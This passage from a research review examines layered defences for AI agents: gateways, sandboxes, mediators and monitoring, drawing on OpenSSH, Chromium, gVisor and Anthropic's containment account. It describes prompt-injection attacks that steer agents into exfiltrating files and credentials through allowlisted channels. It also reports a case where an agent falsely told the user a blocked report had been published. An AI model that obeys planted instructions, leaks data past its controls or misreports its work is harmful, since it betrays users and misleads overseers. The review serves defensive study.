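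The judge failed because of a token limit. SafeAgents allowed it 256 tokens per answer, and in 12 of 18 cases it apparently used them all before reaching a verdict. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the 18 cases with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge refused every call. They didn't test whether it would also refuse harmless calls.

A working judge would not have prevented the two disclosures through the mediator, because the scanner did not flag those requests and so never sent them to the judge. The judge ran on the same model as the agent, and research on correlated errors gives reason to distrust that setup. But this experiment can't show whether the shared model mattered, because the judge never approved anything.

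SafeAgents also added no measurable protection to OpenShell when there was no mediator, because OpenShell alone had already stopped everything the scoring could detect. The guard matters most for mediated requests, but there it missed the disclosures in the task built to test them.

### Permitting only known messages

The content check in the main experiments works as a denylist, so it has to recognise a secret in whatever form the agent sends it. Singh and Srinivasa also tried an allowlist, with a mediator that delivers only messages on a short list. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours allowlists.

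The first rule permitted only four exact texts, sent to one address. It blocked both attack messages, but also both legitimate reports, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n and the rule required an actual line break. The agent had copied this notation from the project's instructions. Singh and Srinivasa then wrote a rule that treats common ways of writing a line break as equivalent. In four further runs, it blocked both attacks and let both reports through.

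The exact rule's drawback came from how it handled formatting, which an operator could fix without letting the secret through. The solution depended on the report having almost no content of its own, because nobody can list every acceptable version of a free-text summary in advance. An operator could instead restrict the report to a few fixed fields, such as a status chosen from a menu, if that tells readers enough.

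After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent stopped trying and told the user it had published the report. Someone relying on the agent's account would have concluded that the rule blocked nothing.

### How far these results reach

All the main results come from one small model, tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves, two runs per task and an attacker who doesn't adapt. A stronger model might ignore more of the planted instructions, or carry out the ones it accepts more resourcefully. The experiments show that these failures happen, which refutes the idea that approving a destination is sufficient, but they can't show how often the failures happen in practice.

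Both authors work at Suprep AI Labs. They built the mediator, so its lack of a content rule is not a flaw in SafeAgents or OpenShell. The paper has no statement of competing interests and leaves unclear who makes SafeAgents, so a tie is possible but unconfirmed. The results are not favorable to SafeAgents, so promotion is an unlikely motive. Other researchers can't check the scoring because the saved files and requests are not yet public.

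### Gateways tested alone

Three other evaluations from 2026 measure a gateway without a sandbox. In each, the developers tested their own system.

Kodathala's gateway stopped every attempt in the main test, but the models were much less consistent on their own. Those that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused only half. In another test, Kodathala gave the models logs of increasing length that contained a hidden instruction to send out data. Some models refused the instruction in a short log but obeyed it in a longer one. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts because its rules don't depend on the surrounding text.

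The gateway also checks a cryptographic signature on each user message to establish who sent it. Kodathala compared the full design with a version that checks only the arguments of each call, using nine cases based on a published study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, an impostor requested something that the agent's owner could legitimately do. A rule that ignores identity cannot block such a request without also blocking it for the owner.

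The banking test mentioned earlier, in which the gateway reduced benign utility, provides less evidence about protection. It used AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Both models already resisted every attack without a defence, so the gateway couldn't lower the success rate, though it did block seven calls that would have served the attacker. With the gateway, one model completed 40% of legitimate tasks during attacks, down from 60%. Kodathala acknowledges both the bypass through built-in tools and the need for a direct comparison with rival designs.

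*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much stronger attacker. In its gateway, a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so that planted text can't influence the rules. The policy can depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount from that list.

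To test security, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controls the agent and can deceive any model that reads untrusted text. They then checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. For part of the search, they gave another agent the policy and had it look for such a sequence. This is closer to an adaptive attack than any fixed set of planted texts.

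The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote the policies. A list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, Tiffany and colleagues aimed the attacks at tools that the task itself needed. There the policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, while the list ruled out 32%. On a smaller subset of Toolathlon with four models, the policies ruled out 62.5% to 85% of attacks.

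These policies had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with policies finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without one. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within four percentage points of the unrestricted agent's. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy takes time.

Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass their gateway, but they report that its rules allowed some attacks. On Toolathlon, 84% of the successful attacks depended on meaning, such as false statements in a file that the agent was supposed to write. Most of the others exploited an unnecessarily loose policy, for example one that named a folder instead of a file. Vague user requests also lead to loose policies.

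A sandbox would not stop most of these attacks either, because the agent has to write the file to do its job. But a sandbox helps most when an agent can run arbitrary code and terminal commands, and the evaluation did not test this. Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python code and restricted its terminal commands. A coding agent needs such tools, so the sandbox has to cover them.

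In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a language model to act as the guard. They generated policies, such as a $500 limit on transfers, and requests meant to make an agent break them. Every violation in their tests uses a permitted tool, so the guard can't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools.

When the agent didn't know the policy, it broke it in more than 98% of the attack cases. Including the policy in the agent's instructions reduced this to about 15% in one test set and 13% in a second set with less familiar scenarios. The trained guard reduced it further, to 8.22% and 7.89%, but it also blocked something in 7.48% and 5.92% of the legitimate cases.

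Training made the guard better at stopping attacks but roughly twice as likely to obstruct legitimate work, the same trade-off that the sandbox faces. Before training, the guard missed 19.63% of attacks in the main test set and interfered with 3.55% of legitimate cases. On a different benchmark, with longer records of several agents working together, it still missed 18.75% of violations and blocked something in two-thirds of the legitimate records. There were only 18 legitimate records, and each contained many calls, so a single false alarm was enough for a record to be counted.

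Shang and colleagues list further gaps. Their policies are artificial, each violation can be detected from a single call, and the attacks don't adapt to the guard. They didn't measure whether the agent finished its tasks or compare the trained guard with exact rules written in code. Where such rules are complete, they recommend using them directly.

The failure rates in these three evaluations can't be compared directly because the attackers and policies differ so much. But they suggest that a gateway works best when an attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, and much worse when the attack uses the task's own tools. The clearest example is the simple list of tools, which stopped over 80% of attacks on AgentDojo but 32% on Toolathlon.

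### The missing experiment

SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tests sandboxes separately. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported in March 2026 that models in the benchmark escaped from containers with well-known configuration mistakes but failed the harder scenarios. Later events have made that result out of date.

None of these experiments measures how often a sandbox stops an adaptive attacker once the gateway has failed. The closest figure comes from Singh and Srinivasa's expanded set, where the guard alone let harm through in six runs. On the same tasks, the sandbox alone let none through, while the combination with a mediator let through four. The sandbox's failure rate on the guard's mistakes could therefore be zero without a mediator and two-thirds with one. If the six cases were independent, the zero would still be consistent with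 a true failure rate of up to 39%.

A better experiment would first collect harmful actions that a working gateway permits. The testers would then run each one with the sandbox in place, and let the attacker see the refusals and try again. To show with 95% confidence that the sandbox fails in fewer than 1% of these cases, they would need about 300 separate gateway failures with no sandbox failures. If the gateway permits one attack in 100, finding 300 failures would take about 30,000 attacks.

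Tiffany and colleagues' search may be an easier way to find them, because it looks for attacks that fit a known policy. It left about 75 successful attacks on Toolathlon, but many of them act through online services that a sandbox around the agent doesn't control. A useful collection would need many more attacks that run code and should count each attack once, however many times the attacker retries it.

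## Older software built on the assumption that one layer is lost

Older software has a long record that experiments with agents still lack. The developers of a login server, a web browser and two systems for isolating cloud workloads all assumed that attackers would take over the part that handles untrusted input, and tried to limit what those attackers could do next. Attackers and researchers have tested the oldest of these designs for more than twenty years.

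### How OpenSSH separates privileges

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server needs the privileges of root, the Unix administrator's account, to use the machine's secret key and create terminals for users. Originally, the process with these privileges also read data sent by anyone on the internet, so a programming error in the network code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

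In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split this process in two. An unprivileged child reads the network traffic, and a privileged parent, the monitor, does the few things that need root. They assume that an attacker can gain complete control of the child and make any system call its account allows. The child therefore runs under an otherwise unused account and can see only an empty directory, where it can't create files. They also assume that the kernel's system calls are secure.

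The child has to request any privileged operation from the monitor. Before login it can request numbers for the key exchange, a signature that proves the server's identity, and checks on a user name, password or key. It receives the signature but never the signing key. The monitor accepts these requests only in a fixed order, starting with the two for the key exchange, then the user name check, then an attempt to authenticate. If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down.

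The monitor acts as both gateway and mediator, since it checks each request and carries out those it allows. Provos and colleagues built it into the program because an outside sandbox can't detect whether a user has logged in. The sandbox would therefore have to permit everything a logged-in user might need, even while an attacker without a password controlled the process. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with that user's privileges, so an attacker who exploits the child gains only those privileges.

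All this took little code and had little effect on speed. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 lines of code and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a 10-megabyte transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

About two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues estimated that the same share of future programming errors would therefore give an attacker no extra privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code.

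### What the separation contained

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" also examines five serious flaws in OpenSSH and a library it used, and concludes that privilege separation would have contained all of them. Some were discovered only after privilege separation had been built. The library flaw illustrates the value of containment particularly well, because no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

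The table shows some of those flaws and several later ones. Most of the later ones come from OpenSSH's published list of security problems.

| Flaw | Where it was | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in a packet check, disclosed in 2001 | Code that later moved to the child | Root before the split, only the child afterwards |
| Error in challenge-response login, 2002 | Code that runs in the child | Root without the split, only the child with it |
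| Spoofed authentication, 2006 | The monitor | A false login, but only after taking over the child |
| Memory released twice, 2023 | The child | Probably nothing, and at most the child |
| Timing flaw, 2024 | Privileged code | Root |
| Related timing flaw in Red Hat's version, 2024 | The child | At most the child |
| Wrong matching of names in certificates, 2026 | The decision to permit a login | Root, in unusual configurations |

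OpenSSH's developers don't believe the 2023 flaw is exploitable. The security company Qualys (2023) analysed it and credited privilege separation and sandboxing with making such flaws much harder to exploit.

The two timing flaws from 2024 can be compared unusually closely because both occurred when a client took too long to log in and the server ran clean-up code when it wasn't safe to do so. OpenSSH (2024) reported in the release that fixed the more serious flaw that an attacker could run code as root on 32-bit Linux, after an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections under laboratory conditions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed the severity to the privileged code running without a sandbox.

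While reviewing that flaw, Solar Designer (*CVE-2024-6387*, 2024) found a similar one in the child. Miller (*CVE-2024-6387*, 2024), an OpenSSH developer, replied in the same discussion that it affected only Red Hat's versions and others with Red Hat's modification. *CVE-2024-6409* (2024), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the worst outcome as code running as an unprivileged user. Very similar mistakes in the same program therefore had very different consequences, depending on which side of the boundary they were on. Nobody had tried to exploit the second flaw when Solar Designer announced it, so the comparison is based on the design, not on two completed attacks.

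The 2006 flaw let the child falsely signal to the monitor that a user had logged in. Nobody knew of a way to take over the child, so a test of the whole server would have revealed no harm. The developers fixed the flaw anyway, as the assumption that the child could be taken over required them to. An operator who sets an agent's gateway to approve everything is looking for the same kind of weakness in the sandbox, one that a working gateway could hide.

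Separation gave no protection against the 2026 flaw. A certificate can list the names under which its holder may log in, and the server compared these lists wrongly when a name contained a comma. *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, warned that an authenticated attacker could gain root access. According to OpenSSH (2026), this required a key entry with more than one permitted name and an issuer willing to put commas in names. Confining the child process doesn't help here, because the privileged side makes the wrong decision itself. A gateway that wrongly approves a mediated action creates the same problem.

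### The separation after twenty years

OpenSSH's developers have kept dividing the server into smaller parts. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (2024) says the aim is to put all the privileged code in a different program from the unprivileged code. The first step was to handle each connection in a separate program from the one that listens for new connections. The release that made this change also removed the option to turn off privilege separation. A year later, the developers moved the login code into another program, which leaves memory once the user has logged in (OpenSSH, 2025).

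On Linux, the child also runs under a system-call filter. Until July 2026, if the filter failed to start, the server logged the error and carried on, so a machine could have run without its second layer, with only a log entry to show it. OpenSSH (2026) made this failure fatal. An agent should likewise refuse to run code if its sandbox doesn't start.

### Chromium's first boundary

Google's browser team made a similar assumption. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size, and that a browser spends most of its time handling untrusted input. The team built the sandbox for when something went wrong.

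In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe a browser split into two parts. The rendering engine interprets web pages and runs their scripts inside a sandbox. The browser kernel, a privileged program separate from the operating system's kernel, interacts with the operating system on the engine's behalf. This design is meant to prevent an attacker who takes over the engine from reading the user's files or installing software.

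To judge how much this would help, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) looked at the most serious browser vulnerabilities, those that let an attacker run any code. About 70% were in the rendering engine, and the other 30% were in code that this sandbox would not confine. They warned that the number of vulnerabilities isn't an ideal measure of security.

The division protected the user's computer from websites, but it didn't protect websites from each other, even when the sandbox held. behuve-research's *Chrome's Security Architecture*, a personal research page, gives the example of an attacker's site that takes over a rendering engine and asks the browser kernel for data belonging to the user's bank. The kernel would supply it, because only the engine enforced the separation between sites.

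This mattered more as people moved their mail and banking to the web, since an attacker could steal valuable data without leaving the sandbox. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions to run next. With Spectre, a malicious page might read other data in its own process even if the browser's code had no bugs, so two sites that shared a process were no longer safely isolated from each other.

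### Site isolation

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome locks each rendering process to a single site. The privileged browser process refuses that process's requests for other sites' cookies and stored data. If a page embeds content from another site, that content runs in a separate process.

The extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by about 9% to 13% on desktop computers, which was enough to delay full use on phones. Chromium's documentation on its process model still describes a narrower form of isolation for Android, which mainly covers sites where the user logs in and is not used on devices with little memory.

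Chromium's developers also follow a guideline called the Rule of 2. It says that no piece of code should process untrusted input, be written in a language that permits memory errors, and run with high privileges all at once. A team that wants to parse untrusted files in C++ therefore has to do so in a sandbox.

Attackers have escaped Chrome's sandbox, but they usually need another flaw to do it. In March 2025 Kaspersky reported an espionage campaign that escaped by using an error in how the sandbox worked with Windows. The attackers first needed a separate exploit to run code in the rendering process, which Kaspersky did not obtain. Google fixed the sandbox error, which broke the attack chain for anyone left with only the first exploit.

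The history of site isolation shows the risk of putting different customers' files in the same agent sandbox. If a sandbox holds files from five customers, a malicious document from one could lead the agent to disclose the other four customers' files, even if the sandbox fully protects the host. Giving each customer a separate sandbox uses more memory and takes longer to start, as isolating sites did in Chrome, but rules about the host's files cannot prevent this disclosure.

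### The second layer in gVisor and Firecracker

gVisor and Firecracker isolate whole programs, and each has another barrier behind the main one.

gVisor's main barrier is its user-space kernel, called the Sentry. The project's security documentation allows for the possibility that an attacker finds a flaw in the Sentry and takes it over. A filter in the host's kernel therefore restricts which system calls the Sentry itself can make. The attacker would then need a second flaw, in the host's kernel, that those few calls could reach.

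The filter also slowed down programs that open many files, because the Sentry originally relied on a separate process to open them. In 2023 gVisor's developers changed the default to let the Sentry directly open files in the container's own directories, accepting a somewhat looser second layer in return for speed.

Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to run customers' code in small virtual machines. Its developers treat everything in the virtual machine as hostile from the moment it starts. Before the virtual machine starts, a helper program called the jailer puts Firecracker itself into a nearly empty directory, takes away its privileges and isolates its view of processes and the network. Firecracker's documentation calls the jailer a second line of defence in case the virtualisation barrier is compromised.

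*Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that the filter around the program allowed only 24 system calls and restricted their arguments. The memory overhead was again small, at under five megabytes for each virtual machine. In 2019 the developers fixed the kind of flaw the jailer is meant to guard against, an overflow in one of Firecracker's virtual devices that code in a virtual machine might have exploited to attack the Firecracker process.

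Both projects can make the second layer narrow because it confines their own program, the Sentry or Firecracker. Their developers know which system calls that program makes, but not what a customer's code will need. Similarly, an operator can't predict every file a coding agent will open, but a mediator that only uploads reports needs one address and one credential, so its sandbox can be far tighter than the agent's.

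The two layers still share a dependency, because the host's kernel enforces the filter. An attacker who had already taken over the Sentry or Firecracker could also defeat the filter by exploiting a kernel flaw that the permitted calls can trigger.

*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) applies gVisor to agents. It recommends putting an agent's whole control program in the sandbox, so that it can repair itself and the operator can undo destructive changes. The policy engine and sensitive credentials stay outside, where the agent can't alter them. The paper calls gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient", because someone must still decide what to put in a sandbox and what to permit.

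Their demonstration shows why that decision matters. One of its three agents runs Chrome in the same container as its control program, with Chrome's sandbox switched off. The container also holds the agent's configuration, including its chat password. A web page that exploited Chrome could probably read the password, though gVisor would still protect the host. Another agent avoids this problem by using a browser in a separate container. Perot and Chen describe the whole setup as contrived and weren't proposing it for real use.

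### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks that much of this effort is misdirected. In 1997 he offered a reward to anyone who found a security hole in qmail, and ten years later he had not paid it. In *Some Thoughts on Security After Ten Years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he calls minimising privilege a distraction because it may reduce the damage from some holes but almost never fixes them. He wants programmers to make fewer errors, write less code and, above all, reduce the amount of *trusted* code, meaning code that can violate the user's security requirements.

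His distinction between less privilege and less trusted code is the most useful part of the argument. One of his examples is a helper program that looked up internet names for the Netscape browser. Stopping the helper from reading the disk would reduce its privileges, but the user would have to trust it as much as before, because an attacker who controlled it could still return false addresses and redirect the user's connections.

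Bernstein objects to some forms of isolation but recommends running an image converter so that it can only read one image and write out the result. A bug in the converter can then corrupt that image but can't affect anything else, so the converter is no longer part of the trusted code. He also criticises his own design of qmail, because dividing it among several accounts left most of its code trusted.

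Chromium's first sandbox supports Bernstein's point. It blocked the rendering engine from the user's files, but users still had to trust the engine with data from every website they visited. Site isolation removed much of the need for that trust. An agent's sandbox can fail Bernstein's test in the same way if it blocks access to the host but leaves the agent with a customer's database and a permitted way to upload it.

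The argument is much weaker, though, as a reason to do without a second layer, because a small mail server by one exceptionally careful programmer is a poor guide to most software. Reis (2019), in the university lecture *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, puts Chrome at more than five million lines of C++ and rejects the idea of simply fixing every bug. Reis, Barth and Pizano, in *Browser Security*, also note that many users keep running old versions after a patch comes out, and a sandbox limits the damage in the meantime.

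Even qmail eventually needed the protection of limited privilege. In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported overflows that could occur on computers with a lot of memory. Bernstein replied that this was not a problem because nobody gives a qmail process that much. In 2020 researchers at Qualys were able to exploit one of the overflows remotely because common installations did not limit the memory of the program that delivers mail. As Bernstein had predicted, minimising privilege had not fixed the hole. But because qmail doesn't deliver mail with root's privileges, the researchers could run commands as almost any user except root, the administrator's account.

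The reply is even stronger for an agent. A programmer can find and correct the line that caused an overflow, but if David C is right, prompt injection has no such fix. Bernstein's preferred remedy would then be unavailable for the model, so the operator would have to reduce what the model can violate.

His advice does apply to everything around the model. A small gateway with few functions and exact rules is easier to get right than a large one. OpenSSH's developers combine the two approaches. In August 2026 they moved a check so that the server rejects forbidden types of key before parsing them, which leaves less code for a stranger to attack before login. They made this change even though the parsing code already ran in an unprivileged process.

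### Microsoft's distinction between boundaries and extra defences

A product can be called a sandbox whether or not its maker treats an escape as a defect. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* addresses this by explaining what the company will fix with a security update.

A *security boundary* separates code or data with different levels of trust, such as ordinary programs from the kernel, one user from another, or a virtual machine from its host. If a flaw lets someone cross one of these boundaries and is serious enough, Microsoft commits to fixing it as a vulnerability.

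A *defence-in-depth feature*, such as placing code at random memory addresses, makes attacks harder but isn't guaranteed to stop them. An attacker who gets around such a feature normally still needs a flaw in a real boundary to do harm, so Microsoft doesn't promise a security update for the bypass alone. It may improve the feature in a later version of Windows or leave it as it is.

Whether Microsoft treats an agent's sandbox as a security boundary depends on the type of sandbox. It treats a container in its own Hyper-V virtual machine as a boundary, but not an ordinary Windows Server container, which shares the host's kernel. It also doesn't recognise a boundary between an administrator and the kernel, so a developer who runs a coding agent with administrator rights can't expect Microsoft to treat the agent's access to the kernel as a vulnerability.

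An operator who plans for the gateway to fail needs a sandbox that is a security boundary, because nothing else may be left to stop the agent. A defence-in-depth feature is adequate only if there is another boundary behind it. Before relying on a product, the operator should check whether its maker accepts reports of escapes as vulnerabilities, publishes them and issues fixes. If the maker describes the sandbox as protection against accidents, the operator should also put the agent in a virtual machine.

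This promise covers future repairs, so the boundary may still have flaws today. The attackers in the Kaspersky case crossed a boundary that Google had committed to defending. Harm done through permitted channels crosses no boundary, so the promise doesn't cover it and no maker will issue a patch for it.

### Survivors and narrower jobs

People study OpenSSH and Chromium partly because they are still in wide use. Designs that attackers defeated, or that cost too much to maintain, get less attention, so these two examples probably make containment look more successful than it usually is. In 2012 and 2013, attackers repeatedly escaped from Java's applet sandbox, which let web pages run small programs on the user's computer, and browsers later dropped the plug-in that ran it. The sandbox depended on checks throughout a large set of Java libraries, and a mistake in any of them could let a program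 escape.

The confined part of these systems also has a narrower job than an agent does. OpenSSH's child process makes only a few kinds of request, in a fixed order, so the monitor can refuse everything else without blocking legitimate work. A rendering process needs more, but Chromium's developers still decide in advance what it can request. A coding agent may legitimately run almost any command, and each new task may require a different service. The older record is therefore good evidence that a sandbox can contain hostile code, but much weaker evidence that a mediator can control the requests it carries out for an agent.

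Some agents could have a narrower job than they do now. For example, a mediator could require an agent that restarts failed services to name the service and then fetch its status before requesting a restart, and could allow only one restart request per alert. Like OpenSSH's monitor, the mediator could end the session at the first request out of order. Such a fixed sequence would not suit a general coding assistant, but it would limit the damage a compromised restart agent could do, even if the gateway approved everything.

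## What operators of AI agents report about their layers

Companies that run agents for customers can report how people treat the controls in daily use and which controls have failed, which neither a small experiment nor the history of a login server can show. Willison (2026) complains that few sandboxes have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. In May 2026 he praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. It describes how the company confines its Claude models in three products and what went wrong.

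Anthropic chose what to include in its account, and the figures come from its own records and tests. But the account also covers several failures that people outside the company had already found and reported.

### One model in three sandboxes

The first product is claude.ai, the chat service. Code that Claude writes and runs there executes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files disappear when the session ends. The code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers isolated from each other. The drawback is that the agent can't access the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

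Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write in its workspace but has no network access by default.

Claude Cowork does general office work. Its typical user can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic didn't want safety to depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The host shares only a folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session.

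The user can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option would prevent an agent from deleting a project's source files, though the agent may still be able to overwrite them. Anthropic also warns that the software must resolve any alias before it checks a path.

Cowork's virtual machine has six isolation mechanisms. The kernel inside the virtual machine enforces four of them, so an agent that gained root there could switch those four off. Only the other two, which work from outside that kernel, would still protect against it. They are probably the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, and the channel through which the virtual machine communicates with the host, because Anthropic credits those two with limiting the damage to the shared folder. Anthropic kept the inner four simple because it relies on the outer two.

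Anthropic expects attackers to plant instructions in whatever survives a session, such as the agent's saved notes or the user's workspace, so that the agent reads them again each time it starts. Rebuilding the sandbox for each task, as NVIDIA's security team advises, would not remove these instructions, because a fresh virtual machine doesn't clean the shared folders.

Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent loop in a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was useless, because the agent couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

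Anthropic also moved the local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra functions, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and some had to work with a database or another program on the host. The servers are now mediators that the virtual machine's limits don't cover, so the choice of which ones to install matters more. Anthropic leaves that choice to each customer's administrators.

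### Approvals and the sandbox they can switch off

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and most of those requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the prompts multiplied, starting within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

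The sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could run most commands inside it without asking. The figure doesn't measure harm, but it does show that a sandbox can save its users work as well as add to it. A person who gets 16 prompts instead of 100 can also give each one more attention.

Anthropic has since added an automatic mode, in which a model decides whether a command may run. This check misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. For example, if an agent issued 10,000 commands and 100 of them overreached, the check would stop 83 of those, miss 17, and block about 40 harmless commands. Anthropic describes the check as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. The 17% figure refers to an agent that gets carried away, so an attacker who words a command specifically to get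 past the check might do better.

Training the model to resist attacks has similar limits. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times.

Claude Code's sandbox has a more basic weakness as a backup control. A privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox, so the same mistake defeats both controls for that command.

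The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nothing in it could grant an exception. For Claude Code, Anthropic supplies a container configuration in which the agent can run unattended. An operator who expects approvals to fail is better off with an arrangement like that, where approving a command can't also remove the limits on it.

### Instructions with the user's authority

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that bypassed Claude Code's checks, because Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file that named a command to run at startup, and Claude Code ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading such settings.

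In another case, the user gave the agent the instruction directly. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a block of text to paste into Claude Code, as a colleague might when asking for a small favour. The text looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the employee ran it. When Anthropic reran the same text 25 times, Claude disclosed the credentials 24 times.

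The 24 of 25 result measures how reliably this one text worked once somebody had pasted it in, not how often employees fall for such a request. The model's defences depend heavily on what the user appears to want, and here the user had entered the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would also have followed them.

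Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have protected the credentials. An egress limit would block the upload regardless of why the agent attempted it, and a file limit would keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox seems to provide only the egress limit by default, since it restricts writing and network access but allows reading. If the user approves one network connection, the credentials are unprotected. An operator should therefore also block access to the files that hold them.

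After the exercise, Anthropic staff discussed the successful text in an internal chat until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic then added a distinctive marker to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### An approved address

Cowork's egress allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Narasimha had listed the model's address among the channels that a sandbox must leave open, and someone outside Anthropic showed how an attacker could use that address.

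A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the API with the attacker's key. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the traffic through because its destination was on the list, so the files arrived in the attacker's account. Anthropic's summary is that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." This is the same kind of failure as the status report in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, but it happened in a product that customers were using.

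Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and by allowing its own API, it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's. File-storage services, code-sharing sites and other services where anyone can open an account can create the same problem. Before adding such an address, an operator should ask what the agent could send to an attacker's account there.

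To fix the leak, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to the API only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine rather than on its servers because, on the servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

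But the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root could presumably disable it, and the limits outside the virtual machine still have to allow the API's address. A proxy on the host would be harder for the agent to reach, and it could probably make the same check, since the host also knows which token belongs to the virtual machine.

### Standard software and custom software

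Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products, including hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux system-call filter, has been dependable, and that the failures occurred in code it wrote around that software. It therefore advises caution with custom components, noting that skilled attackers were testing the standard ones long before agents existed. For the same reason, it spent its review effort on the newer parts when preparing claude.ai for launch.

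The advice is sensible, but the allowlist failure is weak evidence for it. The mistake was in the rule, which Anthropic's proxy enforced correctly, so a widely used commercial proxy with the same list of addresses would have allowed the same upload. The startup flaws in Claude Code are better evidence because they were errors in new code.

The good record of the standard software also has limits. Attackers have little reason to spend months looking for a flaw in a hypervisor when they can get files out through an approved address. The record also covers only three products, up to May 2026. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that in July Anthropic disclosed three containment failures in its own evaluation environments.

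Operators can't avoid custom components altogether, because someone has to specify what a particular agent may do and build the part that enforces it. They can keep that part small, use standard software for isolation, and spend most of their testing on what they built themselves.

### Isolation and the customer's security monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't inspect what the agent was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine, which looks like one opaque process from outside, so the isolation that confined the agent also kept the customer's software from monitoring it.

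Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Logs read later may explain a theft, but they won't prevent it. To cut off an attacker who keeps trying, an operator needs a system that counts refusals as they happen.

Even a complete log may not reveal harm done through a permitted channel. Anthropic notes that when an agent follows planted text and sends data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect the output of network tools before it reaches the model. A small, fast model can do this, but the inspection adds delay and misses some attacks.

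Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but an agent with root access could tamper with it. A monitor outside the machine is safer, and the best place for it is at a point the agent's traffic must pass through.

### How OpenShell divides the work

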